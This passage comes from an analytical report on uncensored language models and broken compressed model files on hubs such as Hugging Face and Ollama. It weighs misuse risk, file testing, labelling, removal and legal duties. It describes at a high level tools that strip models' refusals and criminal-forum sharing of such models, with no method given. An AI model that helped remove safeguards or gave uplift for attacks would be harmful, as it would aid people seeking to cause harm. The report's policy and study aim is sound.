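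This probably did not happen much in the tests by Lin and colleagues. They also had AI judges rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the 12 compressed models averaged about 4.4, almost the same as their parents. Gibberish would presumably have scored much lower. This is modest evidence that compressed uncensored models usually still work, though 12 is a small sample.

A faulty copy can also lead researchers to underestimate what a model can do. Patodiya describes a study of a system called SynConfRoute in which a two-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from Ollama scored zero. The study attributed the score to low precision, but Patodiya's calibrated two-bit versions solved about two-thirds of a different programming benchmark. The conversion recipe may therefore have been at fault, although Patodiya has not confirmed which file the study used. A researcher who tested one bad copy of an uncensored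 model could similarly conclude that removing refusals had destroyed its ability.

### Whether broken models make the risk smaller

A person who wants to misuse a model needs only one that works, so finding that many uncensored models are broken would not by itself show that the risk is overstated. It would mean that fewer models are usable than are published.

Suppose 30 percent of uncensored models fail, each independently of the others. A person who tries one has a 70 percent chance of getting a working model. Trying three raises the chance of finding at least one that works to 97.3 percent, because the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Even if 90 percent of models failed, a person who tried 22 would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works.

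The 30 percent figure is only an illustration. It happens to be close to the share of popular models that did not run when Li and colleagues tried the standard code, but many of those failed only because a package was missing.

Failures are also not independent. The seven bad files in Patodiya's audit came from only three models, and one of those files was available from four places. If an uncensored original is damaged, its repackaged copies will normally be damaged too. Suppose the original has a 15 percent chance of being bad, and each copy of a sound original has a 17.6 percent chance of failing. The overall failure rate is still 30 percent, but trying three copies gives only an 84.5 percent chance of success. If every failure came from the original, trying more copies would not help, and the chance would stay at 70 percent.

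A user can avoid most of this problem by trying models from different families, unless the fault is in the user's own software or settings, which could make every model fail.

A more serious difficulty is that the user has to recognize a working model. This is easy for fiction and fairly easy for a short program, which the user can run. It is much harder for instructions in chemistry or biology, where a fluent answer may be wrong and the user may not know enough to notice. *Guardrails Under Test* defines "uplift" as the help a model gives beyond what a person could assemble from public sources, and points out that confident nonsense provides none. Trying more models doesn't help if the user can't tell which answer is right.

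People who think the risk is overstated can therefore make a stronger argument than pointing to the number of broken files. Compliance tests measure whether a model goes along with a request, and a model that does may still answer badly. Some of the information it gives may also be available through a search engine. The commentary cites earlier work arguing that AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they do, and that terrorists tend to prefer cheap, simple technology.

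*Guardrails Under Test* argues that running an uncensored model on private hardware is cheap and simple, and that no company can monitor its use or withdraw access. It also calls such a model reliable, but this is harder to accept because the commentary acknowledges that removing refusals can degrade performance. A capable model could still be useful to a criminal even if somewhat degraded.

Other evidence suggests that broken uploads offer little protection. Lin and colleagues found users of criminal forums recommending particular models and sharing instructions for running them, which spares others much of the trial and error. People can also use automated tools to remove a model's refusals themselves. According to 10a Labs, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338 a month after the release of one such tool, Heretic. Some of these models may be poor, but users who dislike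 the published versions can make their own.

Misuse doesn't require an uncensored model. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test in which about a third of the responses gave real help with a weapon or an attack, although 25 of the 27 models still had their safeguards. Even an accurate count of working uncensored models would therefore be a poor measure of the total risk.

The existence of broken models refutes claims based on raw counts, such as the claim that 12,000 repositories mean 12,000 dangerous tools, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that a determined person can get a usable model. Faults should do little to prevent misuse on tasks where the user can immediately see whether the output is good. They should be a greater obstacle to someone who needs expert advice and can't check it.

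### What a sound study should report

A sound census would state its unit and definition before giving a total. It would list originals, merges and repackaged copies separately, and distinguish base models that never had refusals from models that someone has altered. To find copies, researchers should compare weights where possible, not only checksums.

Researchers should also check their labels by hand. They could estimate precision from a random sample of the repositories they kept. To estimate recall, they would also need to sample the rejected repositories, such as the 5,367 that GPT-5 discarded for 10a Labs, and look for models that the original search missed.

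The research most lacks a test of whether models in a random sample work. If about 30 percent of originals fail, a sample of roughly 320 would estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points. Researchers should sample originals first and then choose copies of them, so that twenty conversions of one bad model do not count as twenty independent failures. A second sample, weighted toward popular models, would better reflect what users download.

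For each model, the study should record the software version, the chat template, whether the model loaded, whether it ran, how it performed on ordinary tasks, and how its parent performed at the same compression level. Patodiya's screen took about 30 seconds per file, so a similar test of 320 small coding models would need less than three hours of computing, plus download time. Larger models and other tasks would take longer.

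Researchers should count broken answers as a separate category in compliance results, with figures for each model. Readers could then calculate compliance among working answers. Where possible, researchers should also test whether the answers are correct, using harmless questions of similar difficulty if the real ones are too dangerous to check.

Researchers who report download figures should give the date, the number of repositories with missing data, and the totals with and without ordinary base models. In studies of deployment, they should say whether they saw a project's code, a server's settings, or the requests people sent. They should describe a use as harmful only if they have evidence of what someone did with the answers.

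## What model hubs check and what they could check

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code, and both Hugging Face and Ollama have rules about what people may upload. Neither hub's documentation describes a routine test of whether a model works. Hugging Face can confirm some test scores, but only if someone chooses to run the test on its computers.

### Current checks and rules

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware each time a publisher commits a change. If a scan flags a file, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it.

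Pickle, a long-established format for model weights, is particularly risky because a pickle file can run hidden code as soon as a user loads it. The hub lists the outside code that each pickle file calls, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load models only from publishers they trust. The security company JFrog also scans model files for malicious behavior, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, and Hugging Face has a similar arrangement with Protect AI. A file of random numbers would pass all these scans because it contains no harmful code.

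Hugging Face's content rules mostly concern harm. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, from the policy archive ConductAtlas, quotes a rule that users must take "appropriate steps" before uploading to minimize the risk that others could use the content to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, also from ConductAtlas, quotes a list of restricted content that includes malicious code and rewards for likes, but not broken models or models with their refusals removed.

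Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also forbid "misleading" content, which would presumably include an invented test score or a falsely named parent model. But the terms set out no procedure for finding such content, and users download at their own risk.

Users can report a Hugging Face repository as "not working", which opens a public discussion on the repository's page, according to the site's *Moderation* guide. The moderation team reviews reports about comments, but the guide doesn't commit Hugging Face to testing reported models. If the publisher has lost interest, the report may only warn later visitors.

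Publishers can also gate a model, requiring users to share their contact details or accept conditions before downloading it. Gating limits who can download the model but doesn't check its quality.

Political pressure on Hugging Face has also been about harm. In a July 2026 letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked what review third-party tools went through before becoming public. She was asking about Spaces, web apps that run models on the site, after the group AI Forensics reported that several readily produced sexual deepfakes. According to the letter, Hugging Face has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform is not technically possible. Testing a file once takes much less work than monitoring all its uses.

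Ollama's documentation describes fewer checks. *Importing a Model* says that anyone can create an account and publish a model with one command. It advises publishers to test the model first but mentions no check by Ollama. Ollama's *Terms of Service* bar "harmful, offensive, or illegal content", promise no particular quality, and make users responsible for verifying what a model produces.

Those terms are easier to defend for models that strangers upload than for the official library, where Ollama chooses what to offer. Patodiya found that the library's pages did not give the conversion recipe or indicate whether anyone had tested the file.

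### Testing files before publication

Patodiya proposes that registries test each file before they publish it. A file would pass if it solved at least nine of 15 easy programming tasks and its perplexity was not many times higher than the uncompressed model's. If the score was doubtful, the registry would run the full benchmark, and the file would need to solve 17 of 164 tasks. If a file failed almost completely while better copies of the same model worked, the registry would make and test a calibrated version. If that also failed, the registry would not offer the model at that compression level.

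Sixteen of the Ollama files with doubtful scores were tested on the full benchmark. Under this rule, Ollama would have published eight of them and withheld the other eight, seven of which were versions of DeepSeek's smallest coding model. The rule would also have blocked the seven non-functional files. Ollama was still serving at least five of those in October 2026, two months after they were first downloaded for the audit.

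The pass mark is low, though, so a registry that adopted the rule would stop offering useless files but might still offer poor ones. The four-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 132 tasks, while calibrated Q3_K_S versions solved between 13 and 30, enough for some of them to pass.

Running the 15 tasks takes little computing. At the audit's median of 30 seconds per file, testing 2.8 million models, slightly fewer than Hugging Face now hosts, would take

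2,800,000 × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 23,300 GPU-hours

One hundred graphics cards could do this in about ten days, which would cost about $12,000 at an assumed rental price of 50 cents per card per hour. Hugging Face could also start with the most-used models or test only new uploads.

| Models tested | Number | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 2,800,000 | 23,300 |
| The most downloaded 1.5 percent | 42,000 | 350 |
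| One day's growth of the hub in 2026 | about 2,500 | 21 |

By this estimate, a single consumer graphics card could barely keep up with the hub's growth. The daily figure is the net increase in repositories between January and August 2026, so daily uploads would be somewhat higher.

These figures are probably too low. They count one file per model, but a repository may hold a dozen. The total also depends on the mean time per file, which slow files can pull above the median. The slowest file in the audit took 105 seconds. The figures exclude downloads, and a five-gigabyte file takes 40 seconds to transfer at one gigabit per second, longer than the typical test. The audit covered only files of up to 8 gigabytes. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a large company could afford it.

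Deciding what to test is much harder. Python tasks suit models that write code, but they would reveal little about a model trained for fiction and nothing about one that classifies images. A hub would need many tests, and someone would have to decide what counts as working for each kind of model. Some people also upload damaged models on purpose, for example so that others can study what compression does, and a rule that blocked every failing file would block those too.

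A hub could avoid most of these problems by publishing the test results instead of blocking files. Hugging Face's malware scanner already works this way. Files are available before the scan finishes, and a badge appears afterward. A badge reading "solved 0 of 15 easy Python tasks" would warn most users away from a bad coding model, but researchers could still download it. A stricter rule makes more sense for Ollama's official library, because Ollama chooses its contents and the files are meant for ordinary use.

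Conversion software could prevent some faults before a file reaches any hub. According to Patodiya, llama.cpp can't make its very lowest-bit files without an importance matrix, but by design it can still make the two-bit and three-bit formats that failed in the audit without one. The guide to Ollama's own conversion command lists one eight-bit and two four-bit settings, so a publisher who follows it can't produce the kind of file that failed. But publishers can import a two-bit file they made with other software.

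### Mandatory labels

A hub could require publishers to state what a model derives from and how they altered it. Hugging Face already has an optional field for the parent model and can infer the type of modification. It also advises publishers of compressed versions to link to the original and document differences in performance, but doesn't require either.

Labels would make faults much easier to trace. If the failing Qwen files had been labeled as uncalibrated on Ollama's pages, a user could have looked for a calibrated version. Patodiya recommends recording the recipe, any calibration data and the actual number of bits per weight. Outsiders could also use those records to try to rebuild the file.

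But a required field doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Publishers who name a parent model voluntarily are usually right, but those who now leave the field blank may not know the answer or may not want to give it. If they had to fill it in, some would pick any answer that let them finish uploading. This is a realistic concern because most of the model descriptions that Erfan and colleagues examined were placeholder text.

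The hub could fill in many of the labels itself. It can calculate the bits per weight, read a GGUF file's metadata, and compare each block of weights with those in other uploads to mark copies. None of this depends on the publisher's honesty or memory, so automatic labeling seems a better first step than a longer compulsory form. The publisher would still have to supply the training data and the reason for the modification.

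Even a perfect label would not replace a test, since a correctly labeled file, like the five that Patodiya rebuilt, can still be useless.

### Verification by outsiders and AI agents

Someone other than the publisher could check the label. Hugging Face has a limited version of this for test scores. It says a score gets a "verified" badge if the test ran on its own computing service with a particular evaluation program. Other badges mark scores that community members submitted or that link to an outside source.

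*Get a verified checkmark*, an Evaluation Cards guide for a site that collects test results, describes a checkmark for results that an organization submits through its own account. The checkmark confirms who supplied a result but does not show that anyone reran the test, so the result can still be wrong.

Outside verification is most attractive when the publisher has a reason to exaggerate. It would have been hard to get a verified badge for Reflection 70B's scores with the uploaded weights. The original developer may also want to check other people's copies, since a bad copy can damage the model's reputation. Patodiya cites one such project, Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks how other companies run one family of models.

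AI agents could greatly reduce the work this takes, because they can read a model card, install the software and run a test without a person's help. But some of the programs repaired by Li and colleagues' agents ran without doing the task, so a hub would need to check the agents' work before putting a badge on the result. An agent might also repair a fault that ordinary users would still encounter, such as a missing package, so the hub should list the agent's changes on the badge.

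Verification also has to apply to a particular file. The original model's score at 16 bits is no evidence about a two-bit copy, but a repackager who copies the original's model card will copy the score too. The hub could tie each badge to the file's checksum, so that the badge disappears if the file changes.

Users may ignore the results of these checks. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged for problems such as hidden code, and found that GitHub projects still referred to 3,757 of them (22.1 percent). One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 projects, and 24 other models had been fine-tuned from it.

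This shows that a public flag does not remove a model from use, though it may still deter some users. Some of the projects may be older than the flags, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how many people avoided a model because it was flagged. Users may also find a warning that a model doesn't work more persuasive than a security warning, since they can confirm the failure in a minute.

### Relying on reputation

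Hubs would do the least work by leaving quality control to publishers and users. Downloads are heavily concentrated in a small share of repositories, so a serious fault in a popular model is likely to attract complaints. None of the 22 popular community files in Patodiya's audit had unusable weights, which is consistent with this view. With this approach, nobody has to define "working", and people can still publish strange or experimental models.

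Relying on an account's reputation works less well for low-bit files from a well-known source. Ollama is among the most reputable publishers of compressed models, yet its useless files stayed online. Users may have tried one, blamed the model and stopped using it. An account's reputation also reflects all its files, while these faults affected particular combinations of model and compression recipe.

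A complaint about one copy of a model also doesn't appear on the others. A report about Ollama's failing Phi-3.5-mini file would not have reached users of the three Hugging Face uploads with the same weights. A hub that linked identical weights could show the complaint on every copy. This would take little effort and make reputation a much better guide.

### Whether quality control helps people who misuse models

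Some of the models that a hub tested would be uncensored, and a few people would use them to do harm. The case against testing can be put as follows:

1. The tests would cover harmful derivatives as well as harmless ones.
2. Testing would make the harmful ones more dependable.
3. People would do more harm as a result.
4. The additional harm would outweigh the benefit to everyone else.

10a Labs estimates that uncensored models make up about 0.4 percent of the models on Hugging Face. A hub could try to exclude them, but it would first have to identify them, and no one has established how accurately an AI classifier can do that from the repositories' descriptions.

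The second is partly true. If a hub withheld broken files, someone who downloaded an uncensored model at random would be more likely to get a working one. Under Patodiya's proposal, the registry would also make a calibrated replacement for a failing file. If that file were an uncensored model, the hub would be improving it, which is harder to justify than reporting a test result.

The third premise is weaker. People who want a working model can already try several, read recommendations or run a simple test themselves. A test on ordinary tasks also doesn't establish whether a model's answers about explosives or pathogens are correct. The test might help people who give up after one failure, but there is no evidence of how many, if any, there are.

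The fourth premise depends on how much harm the third allows, which no one has measured. But testing would benefit users of all the other models, as well as the many people who use uncensored models for fiction, security research or court translations. Leaving 99.6 percent of models untested to keep the rest unreliable would be a poor way to reduce misuse. If a model is too dangerous to offer in working order, the hub should remove it.

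Malware scanning raises the same problem because it also protects people who download uncensored models, yet Hugging Face scans those files anyway. Few people would argue that hubs should leave viruses in uncensored models to discourage their use. The comparison isn't exact, since an infected computer can be used to attack other people, while a useless model mainly wastes its user's time.

A hub might also appear to endorse the models it tests. It can reduce this risk by reporting only the ability it measured, such as "solved 14 of 15 easy Python tasks". Labels like "approved" or "safe" encourage users to infer much more. Hugging Face's malware documentation already calls a repository with no flagged files "safe", which could confuse someone looking at a model made for fraud.

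The hub should also test models on ordinary tasks. A test of how well an uncensored model writes malware would help criminals, even if the hub described it as quality control.

GitHub hosts some content without endorsing it. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows dual-use content, such as code for studying security flaws, because it helps defenders. GitHub may restrict access in rare cases of very widespread abuse. A model hub could likewise test everything it hosts and decide separately what to remove.

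### Removing models

Removal is also the usual remedy for a model that breaks a hub's rules, but copies can outlast the original. 10a Labs argues that removing an original uncensored model doesn't meaningfully reduce its availability, because other accounts have already repackaged it.

The repackaging is surprisingly concentrated. At least 1,055 accounts published original uncensored models, but three accounts made 52 percent of the 8,164 repackaged copies.

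| Account | Uncensored copies | Share of all such copies | Uncensored share of the account's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | 80% |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | 74% |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | 6% |

A hub could therefore affect about half of the copies by dealing with three publishers. Removing their accounts, though, would also delete many ordinary models. RichardErkhov has published more than 26,000 models, so deleting that account to remove 364 uncensored ones would also delete more than 25,000 others. Those figures imply an uncensored share of about 1.4 percent, not the 6 percent in the table's last column, which may cover only part of each account's output. If so, removing mradermacher would also delete more ordinary models than the table suggests. A hub that wanted to remove uncensored models would do better to select individual repositories.

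Concentration is more useful for improving quality, because a functional test added to mradermacher's conversion process could reach more than a third of the uncensored copies as well as the account's other models. The account already takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions, so the hub could easily propose the test there. The dual-use objection is also strongest here, because much of the immediate benefit would go to users of uncensored models.

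Triangle104, one of the three accounts, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs collected its data, though it is unclear whether the hub or the owner removed them. 10a Labs writes that the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but gives no count of those that survive. Researchers could test this by checking how many of the same originals still have a working copy from someone else. The average number of copies per original doesn't settle the question, because some originals may have none.

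People can also move models to another hub. Under pressure from payment processors, the image-model site Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. Users organized on the chat service Discord to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. Several of the most active uploaders still had their accounts when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* appeared. Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines.

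Civitai's users had advance notice, so they had time to make copies. They were also moving image models, which are often small adapters that take much less storage than a large language model. But someone who has already downloaded a language model can upload it again at any time, and automated tools can make new uncensored versions.

Removing a model from a hub can still reduce its use. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that ending service can make a model much less accessible, although there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. 10a Labs' data support the first point, because the Dolphin family owes much of its popularity to its place in the Ollama library. If Ollama dropped it, determined users would find it elsewhere within minutes, but some developers would probably use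 another model that was still in the library.

Broken models persist in the same way. If Ollama replaced its failing Phi file, the three copies on Hugging Face would remain, along with every copy on users' computers. A hub that tracked identical weights could find the remaining uploads, whether to remove a dangerous model or to warn people about a useless one.

### Legal duties

The law places few duties on hobbyists who modify models, and hardly any of them concern whether the modified model works. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes existing governance frameworks for general-purpose AI as few and focused largely on transparency and risk assessment.

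Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. The provider must, among other things, write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source license is exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

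Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much the original used, a fixed threshold applies instead. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification. The Commission can revise these thresholds.

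Very few community derivatives would come close to the one-third threshold. For a given model, the computation used in training is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a full fine-tune would need about 6 trillion to reach one-third. A hobbyist who used 100 million would reach about 0.0006 percent of the original. Merging, compression and the simpler methods of removing refusals involve little or no training, so they would fall further below the threshold.

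Other rules may apply to a company that builds a product on the modified model. The AI Act has requirements, including some on accuracy, for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Those requirements would still apply to a business that used a badly compressed model in such a system, even if a volunteer had made the file.

The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as its provider, not the company that runs the repository, so hubs have different duties from providers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content, and a host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of such content and fails to act quickly. The Act does not require hosts to inspect everything users upload. A model is not illegal merely because it produces gibberish, so a report that a model doesn't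 work would not normally oblige the hub to remove it.

In the United States, both hubs accept copyright complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Federal law also protects websites from many claims over material that users post, but it is less certain how far that protection extends to AI models. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, far more than a hobbyist could afford.

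The EU's new product liability directive is the closest it has to a general rule on faulty models. Member states are due to apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer pay if a defect injures someone, damages property or destroys personal data. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so most hobbyists would not be liable for a broken upload, though a company that put the same model into a commercial product could be.
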